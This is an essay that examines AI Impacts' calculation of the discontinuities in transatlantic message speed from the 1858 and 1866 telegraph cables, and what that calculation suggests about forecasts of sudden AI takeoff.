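# The transatlantic telegraph as a test case for sudden progress in AI

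## The two cables and the question they are used to answer

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic Ocean joined Ireland to Newfoundland in 1858, but the connection did not last. A lasting one followed in 1866. Before 1858, every message between Europe and North America travelled by ship. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite the cables as an example of a technology that suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend.

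The figures behind that use come from AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence about how AI may develop. Its *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks one metric, the average speed in knots at which a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. The 1858 cable put that speed 2,085 years ahead of its earlier trend, and the 1866 cable put it 1,335 years ahead of the trend up to that point. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning progress far above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years the advance would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 100 years or more as large.

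The 1858 figure means that ships improving at their old pace would have matched the cable in about the year 3943. It shows how small the earlier improvements were compared with the jump, and is not a forecast of what ships would have achieved.

### From steamships to a lasting cable

In the 1850s the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Historians give somewhat longer times for news to arrive. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, says urgent news from England reached New York in about ten days. A steamer could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its messages ahead by overland telegraph. Businesses and news agencies paid well for the head start. Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, estimates twelve days for a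 one-way despatch by the best combination of land telegraph and fast steamer.

The telegraph was well established on land by then, and engineers had laid shorter cables under the sea. The Atlantic project, which the American businessman Cyrus Field and his British partners launched in 1856, required nearly 2,000 miles of cable, more than six times the length of any yet laid. The cable snapped during two attempts in August 1857 and three more in June 1858. On the final attempt, two ships joined their halves of the cable in mid-ocean and steamed apart. They reached Newfoundland and Ireland on 4 and 5 August 1858, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Hunt writes that the success surprised almost everyone.

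The first official message followed on 16 August, and then came a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan. *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Beautiful Failure* (Marsh, 2019) gives almost 16 hours for the greeting's transmission; Cookson gives sixteen and a half, with ten hours for the President's 143-word reply. That is around ten minutes a word for the Queen's message and four for the reply. But according to press reports from that August, Newfoundland received the Queen's message in 67 minutes and then repeated it to Ireland as a check. If those reports are right, the sixteen hours were probably the time taken to repeat it. The discrepancy makes little difference when comparing the cable with ships for a short message, because even at ten minutes a word, 140 characters (about two dozen words) would have taken about four hours.

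Accounts also disagree about how long the cable worked. AI Impacts gives six weeks, following a history of communications by Mischa Schwartz, while Grace gives about a month. Six weeks from 5 August would run to the middle of September, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Hunt, who has studied the project in most detail, describes a month of fitful service and says the cable had effectively failed by early September. American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty Five Years Ago* dates the failure to 1 September. Some accounts give three weeks, which fits if the count starts with the test messages of mid-August. The safest summary is that the cable worked for about four weeks, and never well. The exact duration does not affect the metric, since AI Impacts asks only what real systems could do at a given date and sets no minimum for how long they had to keep doing it.

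Eight years passed before the next working cable, and the delay seems to have been mostly because Field could not find backers. In July 1865 the *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship of its day, set out from Ireland with a new and heavier cable. On 2 August, after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles, the cable broke and the crew lost the end in deep water. Field's group formed another company and tried again the next summer. The *Great Eastern* reached Heart's Content, Newfoundland, on 27 July 1866 with the cable intact. In September the crew recovered the lost 1865 cable, spliced on a new length and completed a second line.

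The permanent telegraph connection across the Atlantic dates from the summer of 1866. AI Impacts counts the 1866 cable as the second, because the 1865 cable carried no messages when the crew first laid it. The 1866 cable was also much faster than the 1858 one, so it appears in the data as a further jump, not just a repair.

### The dispute about takeoff

People who study AI are interested in the cables because they disagree about how abruptly takeoff will happen. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Two definitions of "fast" and "slow" takeoff are in common use, and they measure different things.

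The older classification sorts takeoffs by how long they last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The duration matters because it limits what anyone could do in the meantime. A government might have time to pass a law during a moderate takeoff, but hardly enough to convene a committee during a fast one.

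Bostrom also had a model of what sets the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after crossover, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and recalcitrance to stay level or fall. If so, a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely.

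The guide's author did not think the argument held, and used Google to show how far off crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of staff time and its next improvement arrives about 0.05 percent sooner. This feedback is tiny until a product does most of its maker's work. The author proposed drawing on the history of technology as one way to make such models more precise.

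The second definition uses economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2018, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes it. Takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while one growing at 3 percent takes more than two decades to double. The definition separates takeoffs in which a stage of very rapid growth comes first, giving people a warning and a chance to adapt, from those in which the most extreme growth arrives without that stage.

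AI Impacts applied the same test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory, checking whether the economy had ever doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that earlier period are thin. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be the first in five thousand years.

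Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought the slow version more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and it will already transform the world. Others have expected something more abrupt. One reason, mentioned in a Future of Life Institute profile of AI Impacts, is that algorithms need no factories, so a lucky run of ideas could in principle improve them very quickly.

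Whether AI will progress a lot in a short time is a separate question from whether its progress will jump off its trend, though people often merge the two. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with the face of Everest, which is very steep but continuous, each point barely higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay is about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. That is very fast by everyday standards, but it contains no jump. It would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's timescale and could well count as slow on Christiano's test.

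The reverse can also happen, when a metric that has risen slowly for centuries jumps far above its trend while little else in the world changes. The 1858 cable comes close to this. It beat the record for message speed by two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but it failed within weeks, and transatlantic news travelled by steamship again until 1866. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities addresses the second question, so a metric that has doubled every month for years scores zero because it is still on its trend.

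Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat takeoff as one of the main points on which forecasters still disagree. They want governments to build monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, since yearly assessments would come too late if capabilities advanced suddenly.

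### Why look at old technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* is an AI Impacts project page about sudden jumps in progress, first published on 2 February 2015. Its primary authors are Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. AI Impacts offered a bounty that year for suggestions of past jumps, and contributors worked on the cases until at least 2019. Write-ups of individual cases followed in early 2020. The main page was last substantially updated that April, when the collection covered 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the strength of explosives.

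The investigators had practical reasons to ask whether AI will advance suddenly. They reasoned that if advanced AI arrives in a large discontinuity, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, catch people unprepared and shift power abruptly. In that case, researchers should spend less time working out when present trends will reach human-level AI and more on how to prepare or get a warning. Experts also disagreed about whether progress would be sudden, so it seemed promising to look for evidence that might settle some of the disagreement. The capabilities in question did not yet exist and so could not be measured, but records of ships and telegraphs were available.

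Their method begins with a kind of reasoning that people use at home. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could go through the plans line by line, or could start with how such jobs usually turn out. Suppose also that twenty households on the street have had kitchens fitted in recent years, and twelve of the jobs ran late. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, the past cases that the customer treats as similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs within that class, here 60 percent. The customer then raises or lowers the estimate to account for particular facts, such as old pipes or an unusually careful builder.

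The starting estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. If the customer counts only this builder's five previous kitchens, one of which ran late, the estimate drops to 20 percent. No rule settles which class is the right one. The cases in the smaller class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them.

AI Impacts uses trends in technological progress as its reference class, and its base rate is how often such trends contain a large jump. AI Impacts calls this a baseline for expectations about AI, to be revised using evidence about AI itself. The baseline is rough because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped. The collection includes both telegraph cables, and Grace judged both jumps robust, meaning that each was a clear departure from a well-established trend. The same metric shows a third very large jump, of 1,465 years, for Columbus's second voyage in 1493,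 but it is not among those Grace judged robust.

The research was meant to find out how often jumps occur and whether past jumps arose under the conditions that people cite when they predict a jump in AI. Someone might argue, for instance, that progress is more likely to leap in fields that depend on ideas than in fields that depend on accumulating equipment. That argument gains support if the historical jumps cluster in fields that depend on ideas, and loses some if they have another cause. Testing it requires examining how each jump came about and whether its measured size would hold up under a different choice of trend or metric, which a count of jumps cannot show.

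## How the size of the jumps was calculated

AI Impacts measured both cables with the procedure it used for all the trends it collected. Contributors had used somewhat different methods since 2015, and in 2019 the group tried to make them consistent. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the resulting procedure.

### The procedure

The researchers first chose a metric, since a single invention can usually be measured in many ways. A new cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, might change how much cotton a worker gins in a day, what ginned cotton costs and how many workers get hurt. AI Impacts favoured metrics whose data was easy to collect, and left out those nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

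They then collect the record at each date and decide what the trend looked like just before each new record. They nearly always treat a trend as either linear, rising by the same amount each year, or exponential, rising by the same percentage each year. They tend to call a trend linear if it does not curve upward, and lean towards exponential if the shape is ambiguous. They calculate the rate of past progress as the average rate between the first and last records in the trend, without fitting a line through the points in the middle.

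For a linear trend, the size of the discontinuity is then:

discontinuity = (new record − previous record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous record

In a made-up example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years, which counts as moderate (10 to 100 years). Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a delay from counting as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

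For an exponential trend, the researchers calculate how many years the previous record would have taken to grow to the new one at the old percentage rate, and again subtract the years that passed.

Finally, a researcher looks at the trend and judges whether the jump is robust. There is no formula for this step.

### The records behind the message speeds

The average speed of a telegraph message falls as the message gets longer, because the operator sends it one character at a time, whereas a ship carries a long letter as fast as a short one. AI Impacts therefore had to fix a message length, and chose 140 characters, which it describes in its case study as somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a short message favors the cable in the comparison. Grace estimates that in 1858 a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts used speed instead of crossing time because speed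 roughly corrects for routes of different lengths.

Before the first cable, messages crossed the Atlantic on the same ships as passengers, so the early records are those of the fastest ships. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, by AI Impacts, draws on reasonably detailed accounts of Columbus's voyages in 1492 and 1493. For the next three and a half centuries, the fastest crossings AI Impacts could find were in a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages. Only three of those set records, and all three were so much faster than the rest that they may be errors. If they were real, other kinds of ship had probably gone faster still, but AI Impacts had no data on those. It therefore did not look for discontinuities between 1493 and 1841. It did use the slave voyages to estimate the long-run trend, and replacing the outliers with slower, more credible voyages did not appear to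 affect whether later jumps showed up.

The records from 1841 onward are much better and come from Wikipedia's list of holders of the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest regular Atlantic crossing. Shipping companies wanted the title, and new records came often. AI Impacts considers these data relatively accurate and complete for passenger steamers, though some other type of vessel may have been faster. Historians compiled the lists afterwards from company archives and press reports, and they disagree about a few records.

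AI Impacts had not verified the ship data, and says that it had not thoroughly vetted the message data either.

### Working out the 1858 figure

AI Impacts' summary spreadsheet has the speeds and dates needed to repeat the calculation. The ship trend contains twelve records, starting with the Cunard steamer *Britannia* at 10.98 knots in August 1841 and ending with Cunard's *Persia* at 14.15 knots in August 1856. The spreadsheet lists the 1858 cable at 454.8 knots.

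- Past progress: (14.15 − 10.98) ÷ 15.0 years = 0.2113 knots a year
- Gain from the cable: 454.8 − 14.15 = 440.6 knots
- Years of progress at the old rate: 440.6 ÷ 0.2113 = about 2,085
- After subtracting the two years since the *Persia*'s record: about 2,083

The figure is 2,083 in the spreadsheet and 2,085 on the published page. The page seems to show the number from before the subtraction, which makes no practical difference.

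The speed of 454.8 knots includes the time spent sending the message, which is why it is so low for an electrical signal. At that speed, a message takes a little under four hours to cover 2,000 miles. This agrees with the ten minutes a word implied by the slower account of the Queen's greeting.

The trend's starting date affects the size of the jump much more than the two years do. The spreadsheet also has an estimate of 2.72 knots for the year 999. Averaging from that date to 1856 gives only 0.013 knots a year, which would put the cable about 33,000 years ahead. AI Impacts started in 1841 and so compared the cable with the fastest sustained progress ships had made, which makes the jump smaller.

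### Working out the 1866 figure

The spreadsheet lists the 1866 cable's speed as 35,381 knots, or about three minutes for the same short message. The previous record was set by the 1858 cable, which AI Impacts included in the trend.

- Past progress: (454.8 − 10.98) ÷ 17.0 years = 26.1 knots a year
- Gain from the new cable: 35,381 − 454.8 = 34,926 knots
- Years of progress at that rate: about 1,337
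- After subtracting the eight years since 1858: about 1,329

The spreadsheet also has 1,329, but the published page has 1,335, which matches neither the number before the subtraction nor the one after it. The spreadsheet shows the cables' dates as 1859 and 1867, which seem to be August 1858 and July 1866 rounded to the nearest year. Repeating the calculation with 1859 and 1867 would give about 1,360.

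The rate of "past progress" is the important part of this calculation. One working cable raised it from 0.21 to 26 knots a year, more than a hundredfold. This is why the published jump is much smaller for 1866 (1,335 years) than for 1858 (2,085 years), even though the 1866 improvement was greater, both in knots and as a multiple of the previous record (78 times against 32). If AI Impacts had kept the ship trend as its baseline, the 1866 cable would have been about 165,000 years ahead.

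AI Impacts has a rule that should have limited this effect. When progress seems to have sped up, the researchers generally wait for the third point before starting a new trend, so that a single jump doesn't immediately change their expectations. They followed the rule here, since the trend still begins in 1841. But they calculate the average rate of progress from only the first and last points, and the last point was the jump itself. A least-squares line through the same thirteen records, which gives the twelve ships more influence, would rise by about 8.7 knots a year and put the 1866 cable roughly 4,000 years ahead.

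People who monitor AI progress now face a similar choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common warning threshold for AI companies, which a model would meet by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It recommends calculating the trend over a fixed period. If the trend were updated with new results, steady acceleration would keep making it steeper, and a break from it might never show up however much progress had accumulated.

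### Linear or exponential

AI Impacts used linear trends for both cables. Readers can use the speeds and dates in the spreadsheet to calculate the size of the jumps under exponential trends.

Between 1841 and 1856, the speed record for ships grew by about 1.7 percent a year, which doubles it every 41 years. The 1858 cable was 32 times as fast as the *Persia*. Since 32 is five doublings, ships would have taken about 205 years to match the cable at that rate. Subtracting the two years between the *Persia*'s record and the cable gives a jump of about 203 years.

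With the first cable included, the record grew by about 24.5 percent a year between 1841 and 1858 and doubled every 3.2 years. The 1866 cable's 78-fold improvement is a little over six doublings, or about 20 years of growth at that rate. Eight years had passed since 1858, so the discontinuity shrinks to about 12 years.

| Cable | Earlier trend | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1858 | Steamships, 1841–1856 | 2,083 years | 203 years |
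| 1866 | Steamships and the 1858 cable | 1,329 years | 12 years |
| 1866 | Steamships alone | about 165,000 years | about 250 years |

The spreadsheet does not list the exponential figures for the cables separately, but they can be checked against its weighted averages of the linear and exponential results. The exponential result has a weight of 0.35 for both cables. For 1858, 0.35 × 203 plus 0.65 × 2,083 is 1,425 years, and the same calculation for 1866 gives 868 years. Both match the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet also has geometric averages, which give small values more influence. These are 923 years for 1858 and 254 years for 1866.

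The 1858 jump is therefore large on either kind of trend. The 1866 jump stays above 100 years in both of the spreadsheet's averages, but a researcher who treated the combined record of ships and cable as exponential would call it barely moderate.

AI Impacts' rule was to lean towards exponential when a trend was ambiguous. *description vs simulated prediction*, an essay by a member of the project, says it was not clear when the telegraph arrived whether steamship progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear. If the ship record had kept rising linearly at its 1841 to 1856 rate, it would have reached 25.4 knots by September 1909. Exponential growth would have taken it to nearly 35 knots. The actual record that month was 26.06 knots, set by the Cunard liner *Mauretania*.

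The essay distinguishes two questions that the calculation could answer. The first is how the metric actually developed. Later voyages are fair evidence for this, and the answer is a jump of about 2,083 years. The second is how wrong a forecaster would have been at the time. A forecaster in 1857 had only the early records and might well have drawn an exponential curve, which would have made the error closer to 200 years. AI Impacts mostly chose to answer the first question, partly because this did not require guessing what a forecaster at the time would have predicted.

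According to the essay, a forecaster probably wouldn't have predicted the 1866 cable by drawing a line through the records. The first cable worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as a good telegraph cable normally did by then. A sensible person in 1860 would have asked how soon somebody could get an ordinary cable working across the Atlantic, or who would pay for the next attempt. This seems right, so neither 1,329 nor 12 is a good measure of how surprised anyone should have been.

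### An uncertain speed for the first cable

The 1866 figure has a further problem. AI Impacts assumed a speed of 454.8 knots for the first cable, which appears to be based on the sixteen and a half hours that some histories give for the Queen's message. If the 67 minutes in the press reports is correct instead, the cable was about fifteen times faster, at around 6,700 knots.

The 1858 jump would then be larger, at about 32,000 years on a linear trend or 360 on an exponential one. The 1866 jump would shrink, because the second cable would be only about five times as fast as the first. If the trend included the first cable, the second would be about 65 years ahead of a linear trend and slightly behind an exponential one. An error of this size could therefore eliminate the 1866 discontinuity, but not the 1858 one.

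The project's other data have problems too. In a January 2023 note on *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), AI Impacts warned of uncorrected errors but thought they probably did not affect the page's main conclusion. Having corrected many mistakes across the project by April 2020, Grace assumed that more remained. Grace still expected the broad picture to hold, and would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events in the list of ten that caused large, robust discontinuities.

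### Why the cables count as robust and Columbus does not

The calculation produces a number of years even when there is hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate. The clearest example on this metric is Columbus's second voyage, which averaged 5.8 knots, compared with 3.29 on his first. The only earlier data point was an estimate of 2.72 knots for the year 999. Speed had apparently risen by only about a fifth in nearly five centuries, so almost any improvement would have looked enormous. The jump was calculated as 1,465 years using an exponential trend, unlike the published figures for the cables. A linear trend would have given about 2,170 years.

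AI Impacts suspects that the improvement had little to do with technology. Crossing times vary, the crew had gained experience, and the second expedition was heading for the place it reached. With a longer history of crossings, the slow first voyage would not have been a record. According to the spreadsheet, the jump was not counted as robust because the trend was too short and nobody was trying to improve the metric. On a scale of 1 to 5, the researchers guessed that the effort to improve the metric was 1 for Columbus and 4 for each of the cables.

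Before the 1858 cable, shipping companies competing for speed had set twelve records over fifteen years. Those records rose fairly steadily, and no plausible extrapolation from them comes close to 455 knots within two years, so it is easy to defend calling this jump robust.

The case for calling the 1866 cable's jump robust is weaker. Grace made these judgments personally, and in other trends refused to call a jump robust when it closely followed another one. Egypt's Meidum Pyramid was 1,074 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, but it followed an even larger jump, the Pyramid of Djoser, and Grace thought it unclear how the trend should have continued after that. Grace also rejected one of the V-2 rocket's altitude records in the spreadsheet, partly because there had just been a huge jump. The same objection applies to the 1866 cable, since the trend before it consisted of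 twelve steamships and one cable that barely worked.

Grace may have thought the jump was big enough anyway. When a trend is very ambiguous, Grace requires a larger jump before calling it robust, and a 78-fold improvement is far more than the Meidum Pyramid's 47 percent. But the spreadsheet has only a "yes" for the 1866 cable in the column for clear jumps, with no reason given.

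## Why the speed record jumped, and which measures did not

By 1858 people had been sending messages faster than any ship for decades, though only over land and short stretches of sea. *Across the Oceans* (Laakso 2007), a history of overseas business mail, describes a chain of signalling stations that began passing shipping news between Holyhead and Liverpool in 1827, normally within a few minutes. The electric telegraph opened to the public in the United States in 1845 and in Britain a few years later. AI Impacts' metric excludes these systems because it covers only those that could carry a message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts expected that restriction to make a discontinuity more likely.

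### The distance a signal had to cover

A threshold effect is a jump in one measure that occurs when steady progress on another measure passes a minimum. Here the other measure is the distance a cable can span. If a cable had reached only nine-tenths of the way to Newfoundland, steamships would still have held the speed record. Once a cable reached the far shore, the record rose from the speed of a steamship to the speed of the telegraph in one day.

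Grace describes the same pattern in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. An ocean crossing at that speed would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but the first aeroplanes flew just hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

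The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, was almost certain to produce a jump because of the threshold of crossing the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Grace roughly calculates that even a missile with just enough range for the shortest Atlantic crossing would travel at about 7,000 knots, hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Grace thinks someone who noticed that rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft could have predicted the jump.

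A telegraph cable gets slower as it gets longer. The 1858 cable was far worse than an ordinary land line, and it set a record only because ships were much slower still.

### Whether cable lengths gave a warning

Someone in the 1850s could have followed the length of undersea cables from the newspapers. History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Cable Timeline* lists them year by year. For each year from 1850 in which the record length rose, this table gives the longest cable laid:

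| Year | Route | Length in nautical miles |
|---|---|---:|
| 1850 | England–France (failed soon after) | 25 |
| 1851 | England–France | 25½ |
| 1852 | Wales–Ireland (failed after three days) | 65 |
| 1853 | England–Holland | 123 |
| 1855 | Across the Black Sea to the Crimea | 310 |
| 1857 | Sardinia–Malta–Corfu, in sections | 700 |
| 1858 | Ireland–Newfoundland | 2,200 |

From 1851 to 1855, the length of the longest cable grew twelvefold, or about 87 percent a year. At that pace, it would have reached 2,200 nautical miles in 1858. This forecast is surprisingly accurate, but a forecaster in 1855 would have been unwise to rely heavily on it. It rests on only four cables, one of which failed within days, and a straight line through the first and last of them doesn't reach 2,200 nautical miles until about 1882.

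The lengths also don't show how precarious the longer cables were. The Black Sea cable crossed a distance that nobody had seriously considered bridging, according to Peterson's *The Queen's Messenger*. Most of it was a bare insulated wire thinner than a pencil, with no iron armour. Its maker, R.S. Newall, later said that his firm would never have tried this without the urgent needs of the Crimean War. Two attempts to reach Algeria from Sardinia failed in 1855 when the cable ran off the ship too quickly and broke. After the Atlantic failure, a company laid a line from Suez to Karachi in 1859 and had abandoned every section by 1861. A forecaster who counted only long cables that lasted would have expected success across the Atlantic well after 1858.

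By 1857, though, people could predict an attempt without a trend line, because the company had raised its money in public and the ships had sailed. They didn't know whether the cable would work. If it did, short messages were certain to travel much faster, since even a very bad telegraph would beat a ten-day voyage. A physicist had already begun to work out how well the cable would perform.

### From minutes a word to words a minute

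An undersea cable is a copper wire inside a layer of insulation, with seawater all around. This makes it a very long capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and each signal has to charge it up before the far end sees much current. In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, worked out how long that takes. When an operator applies a steady voltage at one end, the current at the other end builds up fastest around a time that depends on the cable's resistance, its capacitance and its length, and for a sudden step in voltage the peak arrives after

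t = ½RCx²

where R is the resistance per metre, C is the capacitance per metre and x is the length in metres. This is the law of squares. Most telegraph engineers expected the delay to grow in proportion to length, so that a cable 18 times as long as the one to Holland would be 18 times as slow. By Thomson's law the delay on the same core would be about 320 times as long. The pulses also spread out as they travel, and if the operator sends them too quickly they run together and nobody can read them.

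Thicker copper lowers R and thicker insulation lowers C, so Thomson wanted a larger cable. Wildman Whitehouse, the company's chief electrician and a surgeon who had taught himself electrical engineering, disputed the law and backed a thin one. The company was in a hurry and manufacture had begun, so it kept the thin cable, which was also cheaper.

Whitehouse planned to drive the cable with large induction coils. Estimates of the voltage he used range from about 2,000 to more than 10,000. Voltage does not appear in the formula, and raising it makes the pulse stronger without making it arrive sooner. The high voltage also broke down the insulation where it was weak. When investigators later tested a sample with a pinprick hole, the current burned a large hole in it. Whitehouse took most of the official blame, but the cable had been badly made and had sat in the sun between expeditions. Laakso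 cites the historian G.R.M. Garratt's opinion that, with so many things wrong, it was surprising the cable worked at all.

Thomson's receiver was the mirror galvanometer, which was sensitive enough to show the first slight rise or fall of the current, so the signals could be weak. It was already in use in 1858. Whitehouse tried his own receivers first and switched to Thomson's when he could not read the messages with them.

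The 1866 cable had 300 pounds of copper per nautical mile, up from 107 in the first cable, and 400 pounds of insulation, up from 261. With these weights, resistance fell by a factor of 2.8, while capacitance rose by about a fifth because the insulation was thinner relative to the wire. Together, these changes should have made the cable roughly 2.3 times as fast. The new copper was also much purer, and Thomson had found that samples of the old core differed in resistance by up to a factor of two, so the true gain in speed may have been four- or fivefold.

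That is far less than the 78-fold improvement in AI Impacts' data. It is close to the improvement implied by the Queen's message, which reportedly took 67 minutes to reach Newfoundland. That works out to about one and a half words a minute, compared with eight in 1866. Much of the 78-fold figure probably reflects a damaged cable and poor receiving equipment in Ireland, where staff struggled for 16 hours to receive the copy sent back from Newfoundland. If so, the second jump owes more to the first cable's problems than to progress in cable design between 1858 and 1866.

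The heavier cable was harder to lay because it weighed nearly twice as much per mile, but the *Great Eastern* could carry all of it. The ship was available because it had failed commercially as a passenger liner. Grace doubted that so large a ship was strictly necessary, and Laakso describes the alternative of using three ships and joining their cables at sea.

### How much depended on Cyrus Field

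Grace, relying on Wikipedia's account, suggested that Field's perseverance might have moved the date of fast transatlantic communication by years. He led all the attempts, put in a good deal of his own money and founded companies after each failure.

The evidence that Field made a difference is strongest for 1858. After the cable broke three times that June, some directors wanted to sell the remaining cable and give up, and Field talked them into another try. Without him there would probably have been no cable that summer. But when he arrived in Britain in 1856 to form the company, the engineers Charles Bright and John Watkins Brett were both already working towards an Atlantic cable, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables*. British and American histories disagree about how much of the capital was his.

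The case is weaker for 1866. Field wanted to start again straight after the failure but made no progress for years, so persistence was not enough. Investors had lost about £500,000 on the Atlantic cable and another £800,000 on the Red Sea cable. Field got the money in 1864, when the British businessmen Thomas Brassey and John Pender joined him and cable makers had a better product to offer. By then the American company Western Union was backing a rival overland line through Alaska and Siberia, which it abandoned at a loss of $3 million when the Atlantic cable succeeded. Without Field, the two continents might still have been in telegraphic contact fairly soon, but by an overland route that would not have counted on this metric.

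A difference of a few years seems about right. As Grace noted, it barely affects the size of the jump, because a ten-year delay would have taken only about ten years off the 1858 figure.

### Longer messages and other measures

AI Impacts' choice of a 140-character message matters far more. Grace's figure of about 1,400 words, beyond which a ship would have beaten the 1858 cable, follows from the slower timing of the Queen's message:

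- 98 words ÷ 16 hours = about 6.1 words an hour
- 1,400 words ÷ 6.1 words an hour = about 229 hours, or nine and a half days

That is about as long as a steamer took. At the faster rate of 98 words in 67 minutes, the cable would have beaten a steamer with messages of up to about 20,000 words. The 1866 cable, at eight words a minute, could have sent about 110,000 words in the same time. But a ship carried thousands of letters at once, while the cable sent one message at a time. The cable was also expensive, with an opening price, according to Laakso, of £20 for the first 20 words and £1 for each word after that. Merchants therefore telegraphed brief orders and sent the explanations and documents by steamer.

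Short messages could still be worth a lot of money. In 1858 the British government used the cable to cancel the departure of two regiments from Canada, which saved it £50,000 or £60,000, depending on the account. For comparison, the whole project had set out to raise £350,000.

Engineers often rate a communication line by its bandwidth multiplied by its distance, that is, how much information it carries each second times how far it carries it. Unlike the speed record, this measure accounts for capacity, and AI Impacts found no advance in it more than ten years ahead of trend between 1840 and 2015. Its page on this has known errors, and the result depends on the assumed trend. AI Impacts judged that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. If it had assumed ordinary exponential growth, optical fibre would have been 27 years ahead of trend. The data come from a published graph of the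 main types of technology, which leaves out smaller improvements.

The law of squares is also a reason not to expect the Atlantic cable to produce a jump in signalling rate times distance. Doubling the length of a given cable cuts its signalling rate to a quarter, so the rate times the distance falls by half. AI Impacts has another series, for the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables, but it starts in 1956, so it can't be used to test the telegraph.

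### News between cities

Merchants and newspapers cared about how long news took to travel between cities, and that time had been falling for decades. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, found that dispatch times around the world fell by about two thirds between 1820 and 1860. The shortest delay between New York and London fell from 23 days to ten.

Some of the later savings came from combining ships with land telegraphs. After the 1858 cable failed, steamers dropped barrels of news off Cape Race in Newfoundland for a boat to collect, and continued to do so until 1866. On the Irish side, boats raced out to meet the mail steamers near Queenstown. According to The Baron's *Lincoln assassinated*, the news agency founder Julius Reuter ran a private line 60 miles from Cork to the small harbour of Crookhaven. Laakso calls the gain from such relays quite marginal, and the slow arrival of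 the news of Lincoln's death supports this. The steamer *Nova Scotian* rushed the news to a telegraph station in Londonderry, but it did not appear in the London papers until 12 days after he died.

So the cable was still much faster than the relays, and the delay fell from about ten days to 1.3 when the 1866 cable opened. The size of that jump depends on the trend one assumes. Between 1820 and 1860 the New York–London delay shrank by about a third of a day each year. Saving 8.7 days at that rate would have taken 27 years. Six had passed since 1860, so the discontinuity is about 21 years. Assuming instead that the delay shrank by a constant percentage each year gives about 92 years. Converting delays into speeds and assuming a linear trend, as AI Impacts did for ships, gives roughly 460. These are rough figures from a few data points, but none is close to a thousand years, and two of the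 three are moderate.

### Cotton and share prices

The 1866 cable did have a sudden effect on markets. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected cotton prices, shipments and news arrivals from New York and Liverpool newspapers for 604 working days in the year before the connection and the year after. Merchants buying cotton in New York had to guess what it would sell for in Liverpool, and fresher news helped them guess better. The average price gap between the cities fell by 35 percent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and the variance of the gap fell by 93 percent. Average exports rose from 460 bales a day to 632.

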